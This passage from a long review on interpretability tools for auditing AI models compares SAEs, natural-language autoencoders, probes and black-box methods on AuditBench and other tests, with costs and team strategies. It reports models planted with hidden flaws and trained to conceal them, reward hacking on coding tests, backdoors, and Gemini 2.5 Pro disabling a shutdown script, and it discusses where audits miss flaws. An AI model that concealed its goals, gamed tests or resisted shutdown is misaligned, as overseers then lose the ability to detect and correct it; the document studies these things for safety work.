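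Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. No white-box tool helped the auditor find this behaviour. With scaffolded user sampling, the model wrote the user's side of conversations and invented people who worked at Anthropic, and the auditor then tested how it treated them. The auditor found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained version, both with weaker concealment.

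The SAE, oracle and logit lens tools all read activations from 50 fixed prompts that the auditor could not change, so they were unlikely to reveal a behaviour that depends on who the user is. In a real audit, a researcher can apply an SAE to the transcript where something odd happened. AuditBench doesn't measure how useful the tools are for that.

### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the investigator. They ran it on a fixed set of inputs and had a model judge whether the output pointed to the hidden behaviour. Some tools produced good evidence in this test but did not help the investigator succeed. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three causes.

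Agents often fail to use a tool that would help them. In two thirds of the runs where the investigator could use plain text completion, it never did. On document-trained models, the investigator with the plain version succeeded in only about 15% of runs for the behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably revealed. It also used prefilling badly, often starting the model's reply with words the model would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding helps because the investigator no longer has to think of good inputs or keep calling the tool.

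A tool can also distract an agent with irrelevant information. Most of Petri's standard scenarios are about sabotage and other high-stakes situations. Investigators that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those with conversation alone, and half of them used their questions to follow up ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. As a result, they found one model's concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for conversation alone. But they did better on a model that defers to users even when the users are wrong, with 41 successes compared with 17. Honesty steering distracted agents in a different way, because it often made models report faults they did not have.

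Even relevant evidence may not lead the agent to the right hypothesis. For the model that cheats on programming problems, the SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and coding but never checked whether the model was writing code just to pass the tests. Black-box evidence can fail in the same way. Petri's summaries described how another model became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but investigators mistook this for sycophancy.

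A stronger auditor would probably narrow the gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and the researchers expect the choice of scaffolding to matter less as agents improve. Too much information is also a problem for people. Anthropic notes that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or other details irrelevant to safety. It has experimented with an SAE that averages activations over each turn of conversation, which leaves far fewer features to examine.

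### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Target | Auditor | Success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind game, March 2025 | One Haiku model | Four human teams | Root cause and list of behaviours | 3 of 4 teams |
| Auditing agents, July 2025 | Same model | AI investigator | Hidden goal | 13%; 42% with combined findings |
| AuditBench, March 2026, later corrected | 56 Llama models | Claude Haiku 4.5 | One correct guess out of 10 | 35.5% with conversation; 58.0% with best tool |
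| NLA test, May 2026 | Same Haiku model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Root cause | 12–15% with NLAs and no training data; under 3% without NLAs |

Much of the difference comes from how each test defined success. AuditBench required the auditor to identify a behaviour, while the NLA test required it to identify the reason for many behaviours. An agent that reported the Haiku model adding chocolate to recipes and requesting tips would have found real behaviours but failed to explain them. Conversation is often enough to find a behaviour, but it is less useful for discovering a motive the model has learned to conceal.

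The apparently contradictory results for SAEs also make sense given their training data. The SAE that helped in July 2025 was trained on data that included the incriminating documents, unlike the one in the NLA test. AuditBench used an SAE that the company Goodfire had made for the original Llama model. An SAE seems to be much more useful when its training data includes the concept the auditor needs.

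The success rates, 13% in 2025 and 12 to 15% in 2026, can't show whether auditing improved over time. The 2026 experiment used a different auditor model and different instructions, and its agents did not need the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the two results are not directly comparable.

### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

Each flaw planted in AuditBench comes from training on examples of a single behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. A flaw that develops gradually from many sources may leave a less obvious trace. White-box tools helped most on document-trained models with weaker concealment, so the tools' advantage may come partly from the artificial training.

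The same objection applies to the best black-box tools. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own flaw will readily write something similar when asked to continue a text. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with weaker concealment and 82.6% with stronger concealment. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies an average of about 31% on transcript-trained models. User sampling benefits in a similar way if the model reproduces the kind of user from its training data. It is therefore unclear whether the black-box tools would keep their lead on natural flaws.

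Concealment is artificial too. The AuditBench models learned not to confess, but they don't necessarily plan how to evade an auditor. They also play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, so the hidden behaviour may belong partly to that role. A model that deliberately deceives its developer could be much harder to audit.

Some natural flaws do have a simple source, though. Anthropic traced the language switching in Opus 4.6 to one faulty batch of data, much as the auditing teams traced the Haiku model's behaviour to a few documents. The Haiku model also exploited errors that its makers had not trained it to exploit, so part of its flaw developed by itself. Planted flaws are imperfect test cases, but researchers need a known answer to measure how often an auditor misses something.

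Model organisms can also have flaws that nobody intended. In AuditBench, an average of 11.2% of the training pairs for stronger concealment mistakenly used a user's message as the example reply. As a result, some models finished a reply and then made up the user's next message, which happened in about a fifth of the transcripts that the researchers checked. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments, which changed the success rate for conversation from about 37% in the first version to 35.5%. An auditor gets no credit for finding a real but unplanned flaw, so the scores can understate its ability.

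A better test of model organisms would rank tools on planted flaws and then check whether the same tools do best on flaws found later in commercial models. None of the four experiments did this. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) did test the methods that Anthropic uses before releases. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two harmless ones. But the saboteurs had not learned to hide their behaviour, and two harmless models are too few to reveal much about false alarms, since an auditor who wrongly flags 30% of harmless models would still clear both about half the time.

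### What an audit team could conclude

An audit team looking for unknown behaviours has good reason to start with scaffolded black-box tools. They gave the largest gains in AuditBench, and the auditing agent did much worse when it had to write the prompts itself. Petri is a useful addition if the team writes scenarios for the behaviours that concern it and still questions the model independently. A team with access to the training data, including the pretraining data, should search it before relying on a white-box tool to find the cause of a behaviour.

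Activation oracles are worth trying as a source of ideas that the team then checks through conversation. The case for NLAs is strongest when the team has found an odd behaviour, can't explain it and doesn't have the relevant training data. Even then, the success rate is only 12 to 15%, and the evidence comes from one model with one hidden goal.

The experiments give little support for handing an agent a long list of SAE features and hoping that it finds the flaw. They better support using an SAE, preferably one trained on data from the same model, to examine a specific odd reply, as with the omelette. Honesty steering performed so badly in AuditBench that a team shouldn't treat a steered model's confession as evidence by itself. That result doesn't count against steering to suppress evaluation awareness, which has a different purpose.

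None of these tools justifies much confidence in an audit that finds nothing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden flaw, and an auditor finds such flaws 58% of the time with no false alarms. If the auditor finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 4.5%. If the auditor finds flaws only 22.2% of the time, the average success rate on AuditBench's hardest group of models, the chance falls only to about 8%. Real audits would also produce false alarms. The investigator's success rate on AuditBench doesn't measure how often it would report a flaw in a model that has none, because every model had a planted flaw and the investigator could submit nine wrong guesses along with the right one.

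These experiments do not seem to have determined when Anthropic adopted the tools. The company had already used NLAs and SAE features in audits by the time the NLA test and AuditBench were published, though its researchers may have known some of the results earlier. Anthropic also had a reason to keep using SAEs despite their poor results in AuditBench, because it mostly used them in audits to explain behaviour researchers had already noticed.

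## Benchmarks and cost: when a simpler method is enough

AuditBench compared sets of tools over a whole investigation. Most benchmarks for interpretability methods are narrower and compare a white-box method with one that needs fewer resources on a single fixed task, such as recognising harmful prompts. SAEs have lost many of these comparisons, but they can still help in audits, where auditors often don't know beforehand what they are looking for, and Anthropic has kept using them. However, a method that helps with such a search can still require too many resources to run on long transcripts or to rebuild for every new model.

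### Detecting a known target

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for SAEs and gave this research lower priority. The team had predicted that a classifier using only a few SAE features would generalise better than an ordinary linear probe to data unlike the training data, because people can interpret the features. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports that this prediction was largely wrong. SAEs also did poorly at unlearning (removing specific knowledge from a model). The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, often trying to make them reconstruct activations more accurately, and later decided that it had learned far more from practical tests like these.

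Another benchmark from 2025, AxBench, compared ways of steering language models. According to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026), it found that prompting and fine-tuning often worked better than interpretability methods. A developer who only wants a model to be more polite should therefore try prompting first. The result applies less well to evaluation awareness, because an instruction such as "this is not a test" could itself make a model more likely to treat the situation as a test.

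In *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?*, Rahman compared eight ways to detect jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) on six datasets and four models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. On every model, SAE features did worse than linear probes on the raw activations. Wider SAEs and more complex classifiers didn't close the gap. Rahman attributes the gap to the SAE's training objective of reconstructing the activation.

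A little algebra shows how that could happen. An SAE splits an activation $h$ into a rebuilt part $\hat{h}$ and an error $e$, so a probe with weights $w$ computes

$$w \cdot h = w \cdot \hat{h} + w \cdot e$$

A classifier given only the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) loses most of the information that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Suppose an SAE captures 80% of the variance in the activations, and the difference between jailbreaks and ordinary prompts accounts for 1%. The SAE could miss that difference completely and still get a good reconstruction score. Because the SAE computes its features from the activation alone, they can't contain information that the activation lacks. At best, they present the same information in a form that is easier to learn from.

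The choice between SAE features and raw activations can matter when good training examples are scarce. In 2024, Anthropic found that SAE features worked better than raw activations for bioweapon classifiers in a few scenarios, though it warned that they made the classifier considerably more complicated. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, reports a more favourable result from work with the Japanese firm Rakuten on detecting personal information. SAE probes did best when trained on synthetic data and then applied to real data. Goodfire argues that other benchmarks underestimate SAEs because they mostly use well-labelled data that doesn't change much between training and use. But when Google DeepMind and Rahman tested how well classifiers transferred to new data, SAEs still did worse or no better. Goodfire's result is a single case from a vendor. It is a reason to include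 SAEs in a comparison when real examples are unavailable, but not a reason to expect them to perform best.

Orgad and colleagues argue that many interpretability papers lack rigorous comparisons with alternatives. Journals and conferences accept papers for a new method alone, and researchers may dismiss practical demonstrations as mere engineering. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough. An audit team can therefore rarely look up whether a new method beats a prompt or a probe on the team's problem.

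### Individual neurons as detectors

Training an SAE would be unnecessary if the model's own neurons were readable. Researchers moved away from neurons because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, but several papers from 2026 challenge that move. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in a model's MLP layers, which process each token separately, describe its computations as sparsely as SAE features do. They used this result to trace circuits directly through neurons.

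When a neuron has activity $a_i$, it adds a fixed vector $d_i$ to the model's running activation:

$$h' = h + a_i\, d_i$$

This has the same form as one term in an SAE's sum, except that the direction $d_i$ comes with the model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that neurons are easier to understand when researchers look at what they add as well as what activates them. One neuron in a small Llama model is active on texts about password cracking and the Gospels. In both cases it adds the name "John", for the tool John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

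In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search pick neurons using their descriptions, the passages that activate them most and the tokens they promote. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. A trained classifier is therefore still the better choice for detection when labelled examples are available, but neurons can provide a usable detector with little effort when they are not.

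The same researchers compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the original. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors (behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off). The comparison requires the original model, which developers have but outside auditors often don't. The hidden behaviours were planted, so the experiment shares AuditBench's main weakness.

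The claim that neurons are easy to read may not hold as well for large models. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons as sparse, concisely describable and predictable. But *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a little-vetted blog post, objects that the paper's sparsity figures come from one model. In that model, keeping only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for each token raised the prediction error by just 2.9%. The post applies the same error limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as models grew, but the number needed per token, which determines how much an auditor has to read, rose about twentyfold.

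### Finding an unknown flaw

Google DeepMind's team concluded that SAEs are powerful for discovering things nobody has thought of, but that a researcher with a clear target does better to build a dataset for it. In the omelette experiment, for example, a probe for reward-model bias would probably have worked better than the SAE, but nobody would have trained one before suspecting that the chocolate was connected to reward models.

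Running many probes at once doesn't remove this problem. A team could train 1,000 probes for 1,000 possible flaws, but if each wrongly flags 1% of harmless transcripts, a harmless transcript will set off 10 of them on average. An SAE also produces many irrelevant hits, but a person can scan its labels for a concept that doesn't belong without having to predict which one.

Benchmarks for discovery need a target that the auditor doesn't know, as in the experiments on model organisms. Ordinary benchmarks can also make an interpretability method look more necessary than it is. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether NLA explanations contain facts that the model must have inferred from a text, and found that the explanations' score rose during training. They acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on the same tests. The tests are useful for comparing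 two versions of an NLA, but they don't show that an auditor needs an NLA rather than a language model that reads the text.

Finding an unknown cause doesn't always require a white-box method. Google DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. The model was solving maths problems in a computer terminal when it learned that it would be shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled a script to prevent this, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. White-box methods were expensive to apply to such a large model, so the researchers first read its chain of thought. Gemini seemed confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. When the researchers stated that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied, so they ended the investigation.

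This was a good place to stop because changing the instruction confirmed the explanation. Stopping there would have been harder to justify if Gemini had written nothing revealing, or if the new instruction had only taught it what the researchers wanted to see. Behaviour alone was misleading in Shone and Dunlap's study of unlearning. Models scored lower on questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge afterwards, but most of the methods tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Auditors using a black-box test that recorded only the lower score would have counted those methods as successful.

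### Training and running the tools

Using a method requires resources to train the tool, run it, read its output and rebuild it for a new model. Rough estimates are possible for a model with 27 billion parameters, assuming that each activation has 5,000 numbers and that the model does about one multiplication per parameter per token.

A linear probe takes the least compute to run. It needs one dot product per token, or 5,000 multiplications. A 50,000-token transcript takes 250 million, less than 1% of what the model itself needs to process a single token. Training also takes little compute once labelled examples exist, and the examples don't always have to describe the exact flaw. Anthropic used small, generic datasets to train probes that detect when a sleeper agent, a model with a planted trigger for bad behaviour, is about to misbehave. Labelling can still be the largest expense for a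 subtle property, since an expert may have to read every example.

An SAE takes much more computation and storage. With 3 million features, about as many as the SAE that Anthropic used on Opus 4.5, an SAE for these activations would have 30 billion weights, more than the model it describes. Finding the active features would take 15 billion multiplications per token, over half of what the model needs to process that token. An SAE with 16,000 features would need only 80 million, but it would lack many specific concepts. At two bytes per number, training activations from a billion tokens at one layer would take up 10 terabytes. Google DeepMind has already trained SAEs for Gemma 3 and published them in Gemma Scope 2, so researchers who study that family can skip the training.

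Drawing an attribution graph usually requires SAE-like features. Google DeepMind's team recommends graphs as a standard tool for people who already have those features, which suggests that training them takes a large share of the resources. Drawing a graph then takes repeated passes back through the network. If a graph for a 100-token prompt has 1,000 nodes, and each node needs one backward pass that takes about as much compute as processing the prompt, the graph requires 2.7 quadrillion multiplications, or 1,000 times as many as the original prompt. That is practical for a few puzzling outputs but not for every transcript. Tracing circuits through neurons, as Arora and colleagues do, would remove the need to train the features.

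Training and running an NLA both take a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, the main stage of training took 1.5 days on two machines with eight GPUs each, or 576 GPU-hours, and raised the share of variance explained from 0.38 to 0.71. The 576 GPU-hours exclude the first round of training on summaries, failed attempts and the researchers' time. They also cover only one layer, and two would take about 1,150 GPU-hours.

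Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the variance explained grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each gain of the same size takes more steps than the last. If going from 1,000 to 10,000 steps adds 0.1, the next 0.1 takes another 90,000 steps.

Running the NLA can use more compute than training it. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading every token of a 50,000-token transcript requires generating 25 million tokens. If one GPU generates 1,000 tokens a second, this takes about seven hours, and 83 such transcripts use as many GPU-hours as the main stage of training. Sampling 50 positions from a transcript instead requires 25,000 tokens, which takes 25 seconds.

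| Method | Multiplications | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 5,000 | One activation |
| SAE with 3 million features | 15 billion | One activation |
| NLA | 13.5 trillion | One activation |
| Attribution graph with 1,000 nodes | 2.7 quadrillion | One output from a 100-token prompt |

Sampling saves money by skipping almost everything. Suppose that a suspicious passage takes up 200 of the 50,000 tokens. The chance that at least one of 50 random positions falls inside it is

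$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{200}{50{,}000}\right)^{50} \approx 18\%$$

With 500 positions, the chance of landing in the right passage rises to about 87%, still at 1% of the cost of reading everything. But false alarms rise too, and a grader that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 explanations will flag 39% of harmless transcripts, up from about 5%. Landing in the right passage may also not be enough. In the blackmail test, NLA explanations showed no awareness of a test even for tokens right next to where the model voiced its suspicion.

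A sensible compromise is to select the positions with a method that takes little compute, as in the Gemini cascade, where a probe sends uncertain cases to a language model. Auditors could use a probe or a text search to find a few hundred interesting tokens and apply the NLA only there. This could miss anything the first method didn't flag, so including some random positions would be a useful check.

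Activation oracles are a less compute-intensive way to get answers in plain language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned partly trained NLAs into oracles and compared them with a simpler kind, which is first trained to reproduce up to 50 tokens of the text before an activation. The simpler oracles were often about as good and took less computing power to train, but two of them sometimes reproduced text instead of answering the question. Rewording a question changed scores by up to 10% in either direction, so an auditor would need to ask each question in several ways.

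### Human time

Even with more computing power, auditors are limited by how much they can read. One NLA explanation is about 375 words long, assuming three words for every four tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 75 minutes to read 50 explanations. Reading one for every token of the long transcript would take 1,250 hours, over half a year of full-time work, so auditors have to let another model search or summarise the explanations. This is easy to do because they are ordinary text, but the second model can also make mistakes.

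SAE labels are short, but someone has to check them against the passages that activate each feature. Using neurons instead saves training time, but their labels need the same checking. If a 40-layer model needs 320 neurons per layer, an auditor has 12,800 active neurons to examine for each token. A probe gives one score per token, which takes almost no time to read, but the auditor can't tell from a high score why it is high.

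The time it takes to understand a method's output also affects which method researchers use first. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe NLAs as a convenient way to form a hypothesis, which researchers can then check with methods that may need more resources. This order makes sense if a researcher's afternoon is worth more than a few minutes of GPU time, even though an SAE needs far less computing power per activation than an NLA.

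### Rebuilding for a new model

Developers have to rebuild these tools often. Anthropic audited Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and OpenAI published system cards for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and Astra in September. NLA training takes 1.5 days, which fits easily into these gaps of two to three months. For a model ten times the size, it would take about 15 days on the same two machines, though a large developer could use more.

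The main constraint is the time between finishing a model and releasing it. The 24-hour testing window for Mythos Preview would have been too short even for the Gemma NLA. A new research idea takes even longer, as Google DeepMind's team aims to find out within two weeks whether one is promising. An audit can therefore use only tools that already exist when the model is ready.

To get round this, Anthropic usually trains NLAs on a snapshot from before or early in reinforcement learning, then uses them on later versions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs transfer well between fine-tuned versions of the same model, and apparently back to the pretrained model, but say they did not study this carefully. Independent work by Shone and Dunlap offers some support, since fine-tuning in their model organisms reused functions that neurons had learned in pretraining. This would help explain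 why a tool trained on one version can work on another.

Tools that transfer between fine-tuned versions of a model may not transfer to the next generation, because a newly pretrained model may arrange its concepts differently. OpenAI trains new activation classifiers for each model for this reason. Probes are quick to refit because the labelled examples remain usable. An SAE needs retraining and new labels for its features. Neurons need no training, but they need new descriptions because neuron 2,760 in one model is unrelated to neuron 2,760 in the next.

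Reusing a tool on a fine-tuned model is also risky. The auditor wants to know what fine-tuning changed, and a tool built beforehand may describe the new state in terms of the old one. With an NLA, the auditor can partly check for this by measuring how well it still reconstructs the final model's activations. A sharp drop would show that the NLA is out of date, but a stable average would be less informative, because a small, dangerous change could have almost no effect on it. A better test would be to plant a flaw in the model after training the NLA and see whether auditors find it less often with that NLA than with a newly trained one.

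### Where cost decides adoption

Cost largely determines which methods developers adopt to monitor everything a model reads or writes. *AI Safety at the Frontier*'s *Paper Highlights of January 2026* notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind independently published very similar designs that month, both combining probes with a larger classifier. Since both competitors arrived at this cheap design, low running costs were likely an important reason.

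The compute each method needs also explains how Anthropic divides work between SAEs and NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it infeasible to apply an NLA to every token of a reinforcement-learning run, but think SAEs and probes might scale that far. For the Opus 4.5 audit, Claude summarised several hundred thousand training transcripts. If 300,000 transcripts had 50,000 tokens each, a 27-billion-parameter NLA would need about 2.1 million GPU-hours to read every token, and about 2,100 GPU-hours to sample 50 positions in each transcript. In its later audits, Anthropic instead searched training transcripts by SAE features and used NLAs on selected cases.

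Doubtful benefit is a more plausible obstacle to using interpretability in release audits than computing power, at least for the largest developers. Investigating ten strange transcripts takes little computing power compared with training the model. Google DeepMind's team lowered the priority of its SAE research because the benefit did not seem to justify the field's investment. The team also points out that SAE features did not beat simple steering vectors in Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5, despite the effort that had gone into SAEs.

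The two explanations can be separated with a simple calculation. A method pays for itself if

$$\Delta p \times V > C$$

where $C$ is its cost per audit, $V$ is the value of finding a serious flaw, and $\Delta p$ is how much it raises the chance of finding one beyond what cheaper methods achieve. Suppose that a method costs $50,000 per audit. If it raises the chance by one percentage point, it is worthwhile whenever finding the flaw is worth more than $5 million, which it could easily be for a model with millions of users. If it raises the chance by nothing, no price is low enough. For commercial models nobody has measured $\Delta p$, so a developer can honestly believe either.

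*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to judging interpretability this way. It argues that a method may beat black-box baselines without giving anyone a better understanding of the model, and that NLAs also fail as explanations because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given sentence. This is a good argument for continuing to fund research that has no immediate use, but a weaker one for including it in a release audit, where a team has limited time to decide whether the model is safe to release.

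Developers' use of neurons could help show which obstacle to using SAEs matters more. Neurons offer a similar list of concepts to search but need no extra training, which is one of the largest costs of SAEs. If developers begin to report neurons in audits within a year or so, the cost of training was probably holding back SAEs. If they don't, the likelier obstacles are the time it takes to read the output and the lack of evidence that reading it finds flaws that cheaper methods miss.

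## What practitioners say about usability, skills and staffing

Practitioners mainly cite skills, incentives and poor fit with their daily work as barriers to using interpretability tools. Adoption has been easier at Anthropic than at most companies because people who develop its methods also take part in its audits. Since late 2024, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both shifted from trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks to working on problems with more immediate uses in safety work. But Anthropic was already using interpretability methods in audits before its team changed direction, so the change can't explain why the company began using them.

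### Surveys and interviews

Most of the survey and interview evidence concerns "responsible AI", an industry term for work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and related subjects. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who do this work in companies. It finds that companies increasingly use toolkits, guidelines and documentation, and that the work has become more professional and routine. But practitioners often lack the expertise, training and organisational support to do it well, and many tools don't fit their product, industry or stage of development.

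*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, an interview study by Bhatt and colleagues (2020), found that most organisations that used explanations of a model's output gave them to their own machine-learning engineers, who used them to debug the model. The explanations were rarely for the people affected by the model's decisions.

These findings carry over only partly to audits of the most capable models. Explaining why a bank's model turned down one loan is a much narrower task than searching for an unwanted goal that nobody has described. A company that downloads a toolkit also has to fit someone else's design to its own product, whereas Anthropic's researchers can train an SAE or NLA for the model they are about to audit. Poor fit is probably a bigger problem for a small developer, or for an outside auditor who has to adapt a published method to an unfamiliar model. Bhatt's result carries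 over best, because in Anthropic's audits, too, the explanations mostly go to researchers who want to know why a model did something odd.

The review has other gaps. Its search ended in August 2025, a month before Anthropic released its first audit that used SAE features. Of the 161 studies, 130 included participants from the United States and only nine included anyone from Asia, so the review reveals little about Chinese developers. Interviews were the main method, with an average of 27 participants, and only two studies ran controlled experiments. The evidence is therefore stronger on what practitioners find difficult than on whether they would adopt a tool without those difficulties.

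People can also misjudge how much a tool helps. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an 11-week METR investigation. In informal polls and interviews, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive as working without AI. METR estimated from benchmark scores that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025.

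The two figures measure different things and have different starting points, so the employees weren't necessarily wrong. Suppose AI does a share $s$ of the necessary work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The overall speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/12}$$

which comes to about 1.9 if $s$ is 52%. In the same way, an auditor who reports that NLAs save days of work could be right about the days even if the audit as a whole finds nothing more.

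### The actionability argument

Orgad and colleagues think the field has enough methods but no agreed way to judge whether they are useful. They call an interpretability result actionable if it informs a decision outside interpretability research that people would not have made otherwise. They rate such work on concreteness, which is how precisely it describes the action, and validation, which is how well experiments show that the action helps. Concreteness ranges from a vague suggestion that the work "could inform safety research" to exact instructions.

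Orgad and colleagues divide the barriers to practical use into three groups. The first is incentives, which favour new methods over demonstrated uses. Elsewhere in machine learning, a new method has to show gains on established benchmarks, but interpretability has no equivalent. They cite an analysis which found that other researchers cite interpretability papers mostly for their ideas, and that few citations credit a paper with a change to training, architecture or evaluation. This is useful evidence about academic influence, but it would miss a company that applied a published method in an internal audit and never wrote about it.

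Much interpretability research uses small models and simplified tasks. Many studies, for example, examine how a model predicts a single token, while real replies can be thousands of tokens long. Too few studies compare interpretability methods with simpler ones.

Interpretability methods are hard to deploy because users need to understand a model's internals and learn specialised software. People outside the field therefore rarely adopt them, especially when something simpler is available. Most methods also require access to weights and activations, which companies usually keep private for their strongest models.

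Anthropic has both the model weights and the expertise, so methodological problems explain its two-year lag with SAEs better than deployment barriers do. At a company without an interpretability team, lack of expertise alone could prevent adoption even of a method that works well.

Orgad and colleagues propose a checklist for judging whether a piece of research is useful. Researchers should name a specific problem and the people who could act on the result, then carry out the proposed action themselves and test it on large models and realistic data. The work succeeds if it beats standard alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning, works in different settings, leaves the model's other abilities intact and gives its audience an explanation they can use.

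Orgad and colleagues rate a 2025 safety audit of Claude as both concrete and validated, their highest category. That seems generous by their own definition, because Anthropic might have made the same changes to training without the white-box results. Finding the faulty translations that caused Opus 4.6's language switching is a better example, though someone might have found them by searching the training data for mismatched languages.

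Orgad and colleagues argue that nobody can fully establish alignment without interpretability, because alignment concerns what a model is trying to achieve. Experiments with model organisms give this some support, but auditors without the training data usually missed the hidden motive even with an NLA. Current methods are therefore far from sufficient, even if interpretability is necessary.

Orgad and colleagues don't want to require every project to pass their test. In 2021, Geva, who also co-wrote the actionability paper, and others proposed that a model's MLP layers work like a key-value memory. They recommended no specific action, but other researchers later built on the idea to edit what a model had learned without retraining it. A funder who required a tested application in 2021 would have turned the project down. But one success doesn't show how many exploratory projects led nowhere.

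### How two interpretability teams changed direction

Google DeepMind published its new strategy on December 1, 2025, and Anthropic published its own on December 3, 2026, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Both describe a change that had taken place over the previous year.

| | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier goal | Completely reverse-engineer neural networks | Fully understand networks by splitting them into readable components and describing how these interact |
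| New focus | Problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well, chosen to suit the team's skills | Monitoring for unspoken misalignment, finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, and basic research on how models think and generalise |
| Main reasons | Full understanding still seems far off, partial understanding has proved useful, and AI is advancing quickly | Written reasoning may become less informative, and incidents need investigation |
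| Standard for choosing or judging work | Results on practical test tasks | Likely effect on safety work, either immediately or within 6 to 18 months |

Google DeepMind's team adopted sparse autoencoders (SAEs) hoping they would make any activation readable. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in the first six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper on SAEs, *Towards Monosemanticity*, the team learned little about whether this was possible. It could measure how accurately an SAE reconstructed an activation, but it didn't know how much accuracy was enough or what a given improvement would let anyone do.

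The team now grounds its work in proxy tasks, measurable tasks that stand in for the real goal. A task is suitable only if success on it would convince the team of progress towards that goal. The team also recommends "method minimalism", which means starting with prompting, steering, probes and reading the chain of thought, and trying something more complex only if these fail. Curiosity-driven projects can continue, but with a time limit and a proxy task at the end to check the result.

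The main example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* comes from another company, Anthropic, which tried to suppress evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5. Nanda (2025), a member of the team behind the paper, discussed the same case in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The paper describes a broken safety evaluation that interpretability researchers were able to fix, though it also acknowledges that steering only partly mitigated the problem. "Fix" is too strong, because steering had much less effect on other tests. Still, the case shows that a simple method can be useful before researchers fully understand the model.

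Anthropic's reasons relate more to demand from safety work. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and cites OpenAI's similar concerns about Astra. He also points to AI models that carried out cyberattacks or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic has to find out why these incidents happened and tell the public, and Lindsey writes that his team has recently invested heavily in such investigations.

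Anthropic reported using SAE features in an audit in September 2025, before the year Lindsey describes. The new priorities may instead help explain why it added attribution graphs and NLAs in February 2026 and used NLAs on the Mythos 5 incident. Google DeepMind's team changed direction earlier, but the company has not clearly reported using white-box methods in an audit. It has reported using probes in Gemini, and two of the eight people who wrote the strategy post, Kramár and Engels, also worked on those probes. Practical interpretability research can therefore lead to a product safeguard without changing how a company audits its models.

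OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, describes three approaches the company invests in, none of which requires anyone to read a model's activations. They are fixed tests, observation of models in real use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour.

One of its results would still be worth investigating with white-box methods. Models that often engaged in "metagaming", or thinking about how they would be evaluated, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Researchers might have expected the opposite, since a model that recognises a test has a reason to behave well. OpenAI suggests that the gap depends partly on what the model thinks the test is measuring. For instance, a model that thinks it is being tested on hacking skill might ignore a warning in order to score well. Steering or NLAs could help check this explanation when the model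 doesn't write down its assumptions.

### The case for full reverse-engineering

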